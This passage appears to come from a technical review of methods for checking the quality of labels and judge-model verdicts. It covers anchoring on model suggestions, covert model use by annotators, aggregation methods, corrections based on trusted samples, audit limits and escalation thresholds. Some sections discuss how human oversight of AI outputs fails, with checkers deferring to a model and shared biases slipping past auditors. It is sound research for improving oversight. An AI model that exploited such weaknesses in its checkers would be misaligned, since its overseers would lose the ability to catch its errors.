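Raters can also commit to an answer first and see other people's reasoning afterwards. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tried this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who decided whether a sentence implied that a named person had lived in a named place. The rules were not obvious. For example, holding national office counted as living in the country, but working somewhere did not count as living there. Each worker answered and wrote a justification, then read an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer and could change their answer.

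Workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time, while those who went through all three steps ended at 71%. But the second group had already reached 66% before reading any opposing argument, so more than half of the gain came from something other than those arguments. Having to justify an answer may have made workers more careful, or the longer task may have driven away the less careful ones.

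Arguments helped only when workers could tell good ones from bad. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer after reading a good one. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time when the researchers had written the opposing argument, compared with 20% when another worker had. The researchers' arguments were better written, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many of those changes led to the right answer.

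Drapeau and colleagues therefore kept only workers whose justifications during training were relatively complex, as measured by a standard readability formula. These workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they read opposing arguments. At the same budget, the complete procedure reached 84%, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote and 64% for a vote that weighted workers by their estimated accuracy. Buying more votes hardly helped because so many workers made the same mistakes on the same sentences, but workers who read an argument could learn of a rule they had overlooked.

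The design probably makes the method look more effective than it is. The researchers chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard, and the right answer to every one was yes, so anything that made workers readier to say yes would have looked like better judgement. The order of the steps is the more useful lesson. Workers recorded an independent answer before anyone tried to influence them. When the researchers instead showed arguments for both sides before the first answer, accuracy didn't improve.

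### People checking a model's answer

Language models can supply a first answer to every item at little cost, so people often check a model's suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as coming from an AI, but they had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves.

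People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the written rules. In one table the figure was right, but recognising this took specialised knowledge of the rules, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. A developer who measured the catch rate with spelling errors would greatly overestimate how well the same people enforce a guideline.

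The quality of the first three suggestions made no clear difference to how people handled the rest. Their existing attitudes mattered more. People sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more right ones. Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested figure, so we can't tell from it how many errors people missed because of anchoring and how many because the rules were hard. Beck and colleagues do cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic in pre-labelled data and more random in purely human labelling.

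Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the same arrangement on questions that the human checkers couldn't easily answer. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't judge directly, is meant to address this situation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence for what one already believes.

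In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers had selected the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of each person's four. People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation. They would have reached 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

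Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (73% against 69%), but the difference was not statistically significant. They were more accurate on questions that the model had got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. In 72 conversations, someone reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Both would happen less often with a model that is consistently wrong.

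Participants in the second study had more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a model-written list of points to research.

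The freelancers ended at 74% accuracy without the list and 73% with it, almost the same as the model's 75%. On average, they were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the later part of the study, when they earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, including claims that didn't settle the question. A checker will find plenty of such support in a wrong answer made mostly of true statements.

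Ten other freelancers did the same research without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%, so the model's help had no visible effect on average accuracy. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 for those who saw the model's answers without the list. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored lower than nearly all of them. The group was tiny and not randomly assigned, but anchoring would produce this pattern. If people who see the same answer also make the same mistakes, a panel of them has a lower effective number of raters than an unaided panel with the same average accuracy.

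These results also cast doubt on an earlier success by Bowman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that people working with a language model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they had longer conversations with the model. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. That works when people know things the model doesn't, so the advantage shrinks as models learn more. Hiding the model's answer may not prevent this deference, because checkers may still lean towards what they guess a capable model would say.

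### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Labels that people have checked often become the standard for measuring models. If the model being measured also suggested those labels, the test is partly circular. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 annotators. The main material was 200 quotations from community discussions in New York about health and vaccination. Five people tagged each quotation with any themes that applied, and a theme became a final label if at least three of them chose it.

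When annotators couldn't see the tags GPT-4 suggested, their final labels included 40% of them. When they could, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page displayed the tags. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the increase. Annotators who saw the suggestions reported feeling more confident but didn't work faster, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may have slowed them down.

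Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that match the reference with the share of the reference tags that the model finds. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. When they repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.1, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, though neither model had changed its answers.

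The suggestions also changed the study's apparent findings about the community. Unaided annotators found four quotations in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's tags found 19. It is hard to know which number is more accurate because the themes are open to interpretation and the study had no independent answer key. Annotators may have adopted the interpretation of the theme reflected in GPT-4's tags, or the tags may have helped them find examples they would otherwise have missed.

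In the running example, suppose a judge model is right on only 60% of pairs. If people who are right 80% of the time label the pairs blind, and their mistakes are independent of the model's, the model would match their labels on 56% of pairs. Now suppose the same people see the model's label first and accept it half the time without thinking. The match rate rises to 78%, while the accuracy of the human labels falls from 80% to 70%. The judge model would look much better because the developer is checking it against labels it influenced.

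A small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) shows why developers may still show annotators a model's suggestions. Two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 pieces of text, and agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. They kept the labels visible for another 160 pieces. This suggests anchoring can be weak on some tasks, but two annotators are too few to establish this, and the test measured agreement rather than accuracy.

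*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a compromise in which annotators, who labelled more than 10,000 items, made an initial judgement before seeing the model's output. An expert later reviewed items selected mainly for disagreement. In several cases, the model's output reflected a clue the annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, suggesting that the speaker was vegetarian. A developer who keeps both the first answer and the revised one can score the model against the first and use the second for training. The compromise gives up most of the time saved by showing suggestions from the start, and annotators may still change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's output.

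### Annotators who use models privately

The developer can control suggestions that appear on its own labelling page, but annotators can also consult a model in another window. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West published an early estimate of how often this happened. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts, used keystroke data and a classifier to identify model-written text, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

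That estimate is more than three years old and doesn't carry over directly to preference labels. Copying a choice between two answers saves much less typing than pasting in a finished summary. But reading two long technical answers is slow, and today's models can produce a verdict and a plausible justification in seconds. A copied choice also contains no distinctive prose for a detector to examine.

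Nvidia and Scale AI take precautions against annotators using models, and so did Recchia and colleagues, who banned generative AI in their second study and had participants record their screens while doing research. These precautions show that the concern is widespread, but not how many annotators use models today.

Even moderate use of models by human raters would weaken a human layer. Suppose the developer in the running example buys one label per pair from a judge model and one from a person, each right 80% of the time with independent mistakes. If people secretly copied the same judge model's label on a third of the pairs, both labels would be wrong on about 930 pairs instead of 400, and agreement would rise from 68% to 79%. Seeing the higher agreement, the developer might relax the checks. Copying from a different model would do less damage, but probably not much less if the two models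 share many errors, as the models in Kohli's panel did.

Ordinary seeded items may not catch an annotator who copies from a strong model, because the annotator will pass any item the model can answer. Items on which popular models are known to give a particular wrong answer would be more useful. An annotator who repeats several of those answers has probably consulted a model, although the developer would first need to check that unaided people don't give the same wrong answers.

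## Estimating how often raters and auditors are wrong

Seeded items work only if somebody already knows the answers. A developer who has several labels per pair but no answer key can still estimate each rater's error rate from how the raters agree and disagree, provided their mistakes are independent. If the raters share a bias, the estimate can be badly wrong, and the developer needs a sample with trusted labels.

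### Error rates without an answer key

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for estimating raters' error rates when the true labels are unknown. It starts from a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and estimates the error rates by counting how often each rater disagrees with that guess. It then uses those error rates to weigh the votes on each item and calculate which label is probably right. The two steps repeat until the results settle.

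Each rater gets a confusion table, which records how often they give each label for each correct label. With two labels, two numbers determine the whole table: how often the rater chooses A when A is correct, and how often they choose A when B is correct.

Suppose three annotators label ten pairs. The last column shows the result of one round, explained below.

| Number of pairs | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority | Probability that A is right, after one round |
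|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A | A | A | 100% |
| 1 | A | B | A | A | 100% |
| 1 | A | A | B | A | 100% |
| 1 | B | A | A | A | 44% |
| 1 | B | B | B | B | 2% |
| 2 | B | A | B | B | 12% |
| 2 | B | B | A | B | 12% |

The majority favours A on five pairs and B on five. Suppose we treat those verdicts as true. Annotator 1 chose A on four of the five A pairs and none of the B pairs. Annotators 2 and 3 each chose A on four of the A pairs and two of the B pairs.

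The second half of the round uses these rates to recalculate the probability that A is right for each pair. On the fourth row, annotator 1 chose B and the other two chose A. If A is right, the probability of those votes is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. If B is right, it is 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Since A and B started out equally common, the probability that A is right is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.16), or 44%. B is now more likely despite having only one of the three votes, because annotators 2 and 3 often choose A when B is right.

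The next round counts that pair as 44% of an A and 56% of a B, recalculates the confusion tables, and lowers the pair's probability of being an A to 33%. Ten pairs are far too few for real use. For example, Annotator 1 never mislabeled a B pair, so the method treats every A from that annotator as certain. Developers can avoid this by adding a few imaginary observations to each table.

For two labels, the method amounts to a weighted vote. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the weight of rater j as

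w_j = ln[ α_j β_j / ((1 − α_j)(1 − β_j)) ]

where α_j is how often the rater chooses A when A is right and β_j is how often they choose B when B is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time on both gets a weight of 4.4, and annotators 2 and 3 get 1.8. The weight is zero for a rater whose choices have nothing to do with the truth.

### How a biased majority earns a good score

The calculation multiplied the three annotators' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are conditionally independent. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 both favour long answers and get the same 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs wrong, while annotator 3 gets every pair right. All three agree on 8,000 pairs, and annotator 3 is outvoted on the rest. The first round scores annotators 1 and 2 as 100% accurate and annotator 3 as 80% accurate. The second round leaves these scores unchanged, so the method stops. A developer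 who dismissed the lowest scorer would lose the only annotator without the bias towards long answers.

A better starting guess wouldn't help for long, because the wrong explanation fits the votes better than the right one. Two independent annotators who were each right 80% of the time would disagree on about 3,200 pairs, but these two never disagree. If they are assumed to be independent, the most likely explanation for their perfect agreement is that neither makes mistakes.

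The developer also cannot rely on a poor fit to reveal shared bias. Three raters choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns (the share of A labels and two rates for each rater), so it can exactly match a wide range of frequencies, including many produced by shared bias. A larger panel leaves some room to test the assumption that raters err independently. Even then, swapping the names of the two labels and every rater's rates gives an equally good fit, so the developer must assume that the raters are mostly better than chance.

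The method has a mixed record on panels of judge models. It recovered little of the accuracy that Kohli's panel lost to shared errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a plain majority vote on six datasets, and it did better on three and worse on three. On two sets of preference pairs, where judges chose the better or the safer answer, it cut accuracy from 70% to 55%.

### Adding shared causes to the model

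Newer methods try to estimate the dependence between raters along with their error rates. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Code each vote J_j as 1 or 0. For each true label y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp( Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k )

where the second sum runs over every pair of judges. The term h_j captures judge j's own tendency to vote 1, and W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together. If all the W_jk are zero, the model reduces to Dawid and Skene's. Otherwise it can count two judges who habitually agree as less than two separate pieces of evidence.

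In one constructed case, three judges vote 0, 1 and 1, and each judge's error rates are known exactly. Assuming that the judges err independently gives a 97% probability that the true label is 1, while the correct calculation gives 4%. Dependence can therefore reverse a verdict, but this case exaggerates how often that matters, because two of the three judges are wrong more often than right and this set of votes would occur on only about one item in 400.

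The tests on real data are more persuasive. With six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the Ising model raised accuracy over the independent weighted vote from 82% to 90% on the relevance of search results, from 72% to 79% on toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% on summaries. It learned from between 1,000 and 3,000 items without their true labels. For six judges it has to estimate 43 unknowns, compared with 13 under independence, so it needs more items per judge.

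CARE, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, looks for hidden causes that affect many judges at once. In the simplest case,

score from judge j = a_j × quality + b_j × length + noise

The method uses only the judges' scores. It first works out which judges' scores remain related after accounting for all the others, then separates direct links between a few judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. The scores alone don't show which hidden factor is quality, so CARE usually chooses the one that accounts for the most shared variation. If a panel responded more strongly to length than to quality, this rule would pick length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items in such cases, so the method still needs an answer key for them.

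The mathematical guarantee for numerical scores has another gap because it requires the judges' responses to the two factors to be orthogonal, meaning that the products a_j b_j add up to zero across the panel. The products can cancel out if some judges reward length and others penalise it, but if every judge rewards both quality and length, every product is positive and the sum can't be zero. The proof allows for small departures from this condition, but not for a strong bias in one direction across the whole panel.

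CARE still did well in practice. With panels of 11 to 20 small models, it had the lowest average error on all six datasets of numerical scores. Its largest improvement was 26.8% over majority voting, a weak way to combine scores, and on the same dataset it improved on plain averaging by 9%. On preferences and other two-way choices, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate on five of six datasets, but the versions often disagreed, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which to use. On a set of Reddit answers, one version scored 70% and the other 54%, while a majority vote scored 63%.

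More checks of the same kind can't settle the matter either. If a label that is 80% likely to be right passes three independent reviewers, who each pass 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, its probability of being right rises to 99%. But on pairs where the reviewers share the annotators' bias, a wrong label passes as easily as a right one, so the true probability stays at 80%. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a calculation that assumes independence can then give a wrong label a probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

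### Correcting a judge whose error rates are known

A trusted sample lets the developer measure a judge's errors directly. Suppose a judge model marks a chatbot's answers as good or bad. On trusted items, it passes 80% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. Let θ be the true share of good answers among all those the chatbot gave. The judge's overall pass rate is then

pass rate = 0.8θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.5θ

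If the judge passes 60% of all answers, θ = (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.5, or 60%. The general formula is

θ = (pass rate − pass rate on bad answers) / (pass rate on good answers − pass rate on bad answers)

which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In this example the corrected figure equals the raw one, but only because the errors happen to cancel: the judge fails 12% of the answers although they are good and passes another 12% although they are bad. If the judge had passed 70% of the answers, the true share would be 80%. If it had passed 50%, the true share would be 40%. The raw pass rates make good chatbots look worse than they are and bad ones look better.

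The correction also magnifies mistakes in the measured rates. If the judge passes 40% of bad answers but the developer, by chance, measures 30% in a small sample, the corrected estimate is 60% when the true share of good answers is 50%. Error rates measured on one set of answers also may not hold on another. For example, a judge that spots a weak chatbot's mistakes may miss those of a stronger one.

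### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids estimating the judge's error rates at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's average over a large set of answers and add the average difference between trusted marks and the judge's marks on a small set:

estimate = average judge mark on N answers + average of (trusted mark − judge mark) on n answers

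Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 100, the judge passes 62 and the trusted raters pass 57. The correction is −5 percentage points, so the estimate is 55%. A 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(σ²_difference / n + σ²_judge / N)

where each σ² is the variance of the marks or differences in question. Since N is large, the width depends mostly on how much the judge and the trusted raters differ from item to item.

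This method does not assume that judges' errors are independent. If all the judges in a panel favour long answers and the trusted raters don't, the difference shows up in the trusted sample, and the correction removes it from the average. The trusted items must be a random sample of the same kind of answers as the rest, and the judge must not have learned from their labels. The method corrects only the average, so the developer learns roughly how many answers the judge got wrong, but not which ones.

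If the judge is poor, the correction can add more noise than the judge's marks remove. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by weighting the judge's marks according to how well they track the trusted ones. A useless judge gets a weight of zero, so the estimate uses only the trusted sample.

The next table shows how much this matters for the judge in the earlier example. It assumes that 60% of answers are good, that the developer has 100 randomly chosen trusted labels, and that the judge has marked so many answers that its overall pass rate is known exactly.

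| Method | Standard error of the estimate | Equivalent number of trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 4.9 points | 100 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the same 100 items | 8.5 points | 33 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.9 points | 100 |
| PPI++ | 4.2 points | 133 |

Using the trusted items only to measure the judge's error rates is worse than ignoring the judge, because it discards their direct evidence about the share of good answers. The best method makes 100 trusted labels as informative as 133, even though the judge rates about 76% of the answers correctly.

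### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) returns to modelling the judge's error rates but makes better use of the data. The method jointly estimates the chatbot's failure rate, the share of failures that the judge flags, and the share of acceptable answers that the judge flags by mistake. It picks the values that make all the observations most probable, including both the trusted items and the far larger set that only the judge has marked.

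The new element is a limit on the search. The method calculates a range for each of the judge's two rates from the trusted sample and considers only values inside it. If a judge flags 8 of 10 known failures, the range runs from about 60% to 88%. If it flags 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 75% to 84%. These are 75% intervals, deliberately narrower than the usual 95% intervals, so the true rate will fairly often lie outside them.

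If a developer fixes the judge's rates at wrong values, the estimate stays biased however much data they collect. When failures are rare, an error in the false-flag rate biases the estimate most, because most of the answers the judge could flag are acceptable. Recalculating the ranges as trusted labels accumulate reduces this risk, although Shen and colleagues' theory covers fixed values, not ranges that change.

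In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that divided items by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when trusted labels were scarcest. With plenty of trusted labels, a version without limits does about as well as PPI++, so the advantage comes from the limits.

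### Why a judge can't replace most of the trusted labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how far any such correction could go. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They prove that no unbiased method using random samples of right-or-wrong marks can make n trusted labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

however many answers the judge marks. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's marks agree with the truth on at least half of the answers but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels.

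Suppose a chatbot gives good answers 90% of the time, and the judge marks 90% of the answers correctly. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers. Even if it flags every bad answer, it must also flag an equal number of good ones, so half of its flags are wrong. By the formula, 100 trusted labels combined with this judge's marks are as useful as at most 180 trusted labels alone. A judge that flagged 10% of answers at random would still agree with the truth 82% of the time and report the right average, but its marks would add nothing, because the developer could learn that the average was right only from the trusted labels.

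Dorner and colleagues also show how an accurate judge can rank models in reverse. A judge might answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, while model A gets those and another 5% right (85% in total) and model B gets those and another 10% right (90%). The judge marks an answer as correct if it matches the judge's own, so a model loses credit on each question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. The judge therefore gives A 95% and B 90%, although B is more accurate.

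In tests of real models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges marked a much weaker model. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. The models date from 2024, but the theorem depends on relative accuracy, so the limit still applies to a newer judge unless it marks more accurately than the evaluated model answers. That is plausible where checking is much easier than answering, for example when the judge has a reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The theorem applies equally to crowd workers standing in for experts.

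### What a clean audit proves

The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who checks a sample of finished labels. If a share p of the labels is wrong, a perfect auditor finds no errors in 300 random items with probability (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, this is about 5%. If the auditor finds no errors in 300 items, we can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the labels are wrong. A limit of 5% requires 59 error-free items, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. The size of the whole dataset hardly matters unless the audit covers a large part of it.

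If the auditor catches only some of the errors, the limit rises in proportion.

| Errors found in 300 items | Upper limit, perfect auditor | Auditor who catches half | Auditor who catches a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |

If we don't know what share of errors an auditor catches, we can't use the audit to put an upper limit on the number of errors in the data. An auditor who shares the annotators' bias may miss almost all of the errors that matter most.

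False alarms distort the result in the other direction. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, and the auditor misjudges 5% of right labels and 5% of wrong ones. The auditor reports an error rate of

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9%

which is almost six times the true figure. About 84% of the reported errors are false alarms. Such an auditor would almost never find 300 items in a row without fault, so a clean audit also tells the developer something about the auditor: they rarely raise false alarms, possibly because they rarely object to anything.

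The Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the right answer, (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 1%, but only if the developer knows the auditor's false alarm rate very precisely. If that rate were 4% and the catch rate still 95%, the formula would give an error rate of 2.1% for the same report. Measuring a false alarm rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 items whose labels are known to be right. A developer who can get that many trusted judgements would do better to apply them to a random sample of the dataset, where about 1,500 would give the error rate itself to within half a point.

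By Dorner and colleagues' formula, even an unlimited number of this auditor's verdicts would reduce the trusted labels needed by only 14%. The auditor is more useful for finding errors than for estimating how many there are. About one in six of the flagged labels is wrong, compared with one in a hundred of all labels, so a trusted rater who rechecks the flagged labels will find errors much faster than one who picks labels at random. To estimate the total number of errors, the trusted rater must also recheck a random sample of the labels that the auditor accepted.

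Published audits rarely include these corrections. In the audits of Humanity's Last Exam by its own organisers, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answer keys, but nobody has published how often those experts were wrong. If they wrongly disputed 5% of sound keys and missed 5% of faulty ones, about 12% of the keys would actually be faulty. If both rates were 10%, about 7% would be.

Seeded items give an auditor a reason to be careful, and they can also be used to measure the auditor's catch rate, but only for errors like the seeded ones. Beck and colleagues measured catch rates of 82% for spelling errors and 31% for errors in applying the rules. If an audit of 300 items found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.2% using the first catch rate and 3.2% using the second.

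An overall error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one type of pair. A random audit of 400 pairs would include only about four from a type that makes up 1% of the data, too few to reveal that most labels of that type are wrong. If the developer suspects errors in a particular type, such as pairs where the better answer is shorter, the audit should sample that type separately.

### Where a trusted sample gets its authority

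All these corrections treat the trusted labels as true. Prediction-powered inference gives an interval for the average label the trusted raters would assign, which may differ from the true average. If the trusted raters favour long answers as much as the judge does, the method does not correct that bias, and a larger trusted sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Sometimes a label can be checked against a fact instead of raters' opinions, such as whether a program produces the right output or whether a quotation appears in its source. Someone still has to choose the test, and faulty tests in SWE-bench rejected working programs.

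More often, the trusted raters are people with more expertise, more time or better tools, which is a good reason to expect fewer errors from them. As with any auditors, having two trusted raters label the same items separately gives a minimum for their average error rate, but not a maximum. They should work without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could anchor them.

For many preferences, someone has to decide whose judgement counts as correct. OpenAI's early summarization project relied on its own researchers, Kohli on the most common answer among 100 people, and Maia Polo and colleagues on human ratings, which they acknowledge can also be biased. Each choice is reasonable for some purpose, but the resulting "error rate" measures disagreement with the chosen group. On the ChaosNLI item about the parachute, where 100 careful people split evenly, any single trusted label would count half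 of them as wrong. A developer can avoid this by letting trusted raters mark both answers as defensible and reporting those items separately.

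## When to inspect again, relabel or escalate

Trusted judgements are expensive, so a developer can rarely afford one for every label. Suppose the developer in the running example can pay for 2,000 checks on the 10,000 labels. The developer could check random pairs, or check the labels most likely to be wrong and pass the hardest pairs to a better rater. The second plan needs an estimate of which labels are doubtful, and a shared bias can distort that estimate as well as the labels.

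### Choosing which work to review

*Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that made these choices in industry for almost three years. Its workers turned restaurant menus and other price lists from small businesses' websites into structured data, and one list could take more than an hour. About 78% of the roughly 300 workers were entry-level. Reviewers corrected their work, and the best reviewers checked other reviewers.

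Two workers' versions of a long menu are hard to compare by vote, so the project relied on review. A model called TaskGrader, trained on past reviews, selected tasks for review by predicting what share of each task's lines a reviewer would change. It based its predictions on factors such as how long the work took, how much the worker had edited and the worker's past performance. Every few hours, the system reset the threshold for review to keep the number of reviews within budget.

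The system also sent some random tasks to review. If the budget covered 30% of tasks, TaskGrader would pick 25% and the other 5% would be picked at random. Only the randomly picked tasks went into training the next version, because the tasks TaskGrader picked were unusually bad.

The table shows how many more errors the best plan caught than random checks did.

| Reviews per 100 tasks | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
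|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional errors caught | 118% | 54% | 35% | 21% | 16% |

Selection matters most when reviews are scarce. The best plan also reviewed some tasks twice, about 14% of the reviewed tasks at most budgets and 29% at the largest, even though this left other tasks unreviewed. Second reviews mostly found errors in different tasks than first reviews did. Of the fifth of tasks that changed most in the first review, only 25% were also in the fifth that changed most in the second, compared with 20% expected by chance. The second reviewers may have been more skilled, or the first may have lost concentration. Without TaskGrader to choose the tasks, a second review caught fewer errors than a first review of a new task.

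Haas and colleagues counted every line a reviewer changed as a caught error, whether or not the change was right. Two of the researchers compared 71 substantially changed tasks with their earlier versions, without knowing which version was which, and found that review had improved 72% of the tasks and made 10% worse. A mistake that both workers and reviewers missed would produce no change, so TaskGrader would learn to classify such tasks as error-free and direct later reviews to other tasks.

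In the running example, a reviewer with a 70% catch rate would find 280 errors in 2,000 random pairs. A gain of 118% would raise that to about 610, but the gain would probably be smaller for preference labels. Most of the menu tasks were nearly free of errors, so the bad ones stood out, and a long menu gives a model far more clues than a choice between two answers. Details of the task also predicted errors better than the worker's record did. In a blog post about *Argonaut*, one of the researchers attributes this to long working relationships, which left task difficulty as the main difference. A developer with a changing pool of annotators might find that the worker's record predicts errors better.

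### Letting a judge pass pairs on

A judge model's confidence can also show which pairs need a better rater. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposes a system in which a cheap judge labels a pair only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if the last judge's confidence is also too low, the pair stays unlabelled. The judges' stated probabilities proved overconfident, so Jung and colleagues estimated confidence by showing each judge several sets of example choices, each standing for a different annotator, and averaging the resulting predictions.

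To set the threshold, the developer needs a calibration set, a few hundred pairs with human labels. For each candidate threshold, let n be the number of calibration pairs the judge would label and k the number on which it disagrees with people. The method finds the highest disagreement rate R that is still compatible with this result, meaning the largest R for which

P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here δ is the risk the developer will accept that the calibration set is misleading. The search starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it as long as R stays at or below the target, α. Suppose α and δ are both 10%. A judge that disagrees with people on 14 of 200 pairs has an observed rate of 7% and an upper limit of about 9.9%, so the threshold passes. With 15 disagreements, the limit is about 10.5% and the threshold fails.

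The developer calibrates each judge in a chain on the pairs that earlier judges escalated. With three judges, each threshold gets a third of δ, so the chance that any of the limits is wrong is at most δ. The chain's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays below α if all of theirs do.

Jung and colleagues tested a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on chatbot answers, with 500 calibration pairs and a target of 85% agreement with people. When GPT-4 labelled every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. The chain labelled 63% of the pairs, used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of those, and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. When the researchers set the threshold from the observed rate, without the safety margin, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each met the target in fewer than 60% of splits.

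The margin matters in other settings too. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports results for a threshold fitted on 200 cases, also without a margin. On new cases, 14% of the verdicts it accepted were wrong, exceeding the error limit. A threshold based on an upper limit would have cut this to 10.1%, while accepting 53% of cases. Some wrong verdicts on security questions had a confidence of 100%, so no threshold could have stopped them.

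### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee of 85% agreement covers only the pairs the judges label, and they left 37% of the test pairs unlabelled. Annotators backed the majority choice 82% of the time on those pairs, compared with 90% on labelled ones, so many were contested and buying more labels might not settle them.

The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate, so, like an overall audit figure, it can hide clustered errors. If 10% of 6,000 labels were wrong, all 600 errors could fall among 1,000 pairs where the better answer is the shorter one, and most labels on those pairs would be wrong.

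Most importantly, the method guarantees agreement with people's labels, so mistakes the judge shares with the annotators count as successes. Jung and colleagues found that the pairs the judges labelled and the pairs they abstained on had almost the same average difference in length between the two answers. They take this as evidence that the judges weren't using length as a shortcut when deciding whether to abstain. But it also means the judges didn't abstain more often where length was likely to mislead them.

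*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) removes position bias from the confidence score by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. A judge that always prefers the first answer then gets a low confidence score. Averaging doesn't correct a bias toward longer answers, because the same answer is longer in either order. SCOPE's error rate averaged 9.7% to 9.9% against a target of 10%, but its guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets, so a particular developer could exceed the target.

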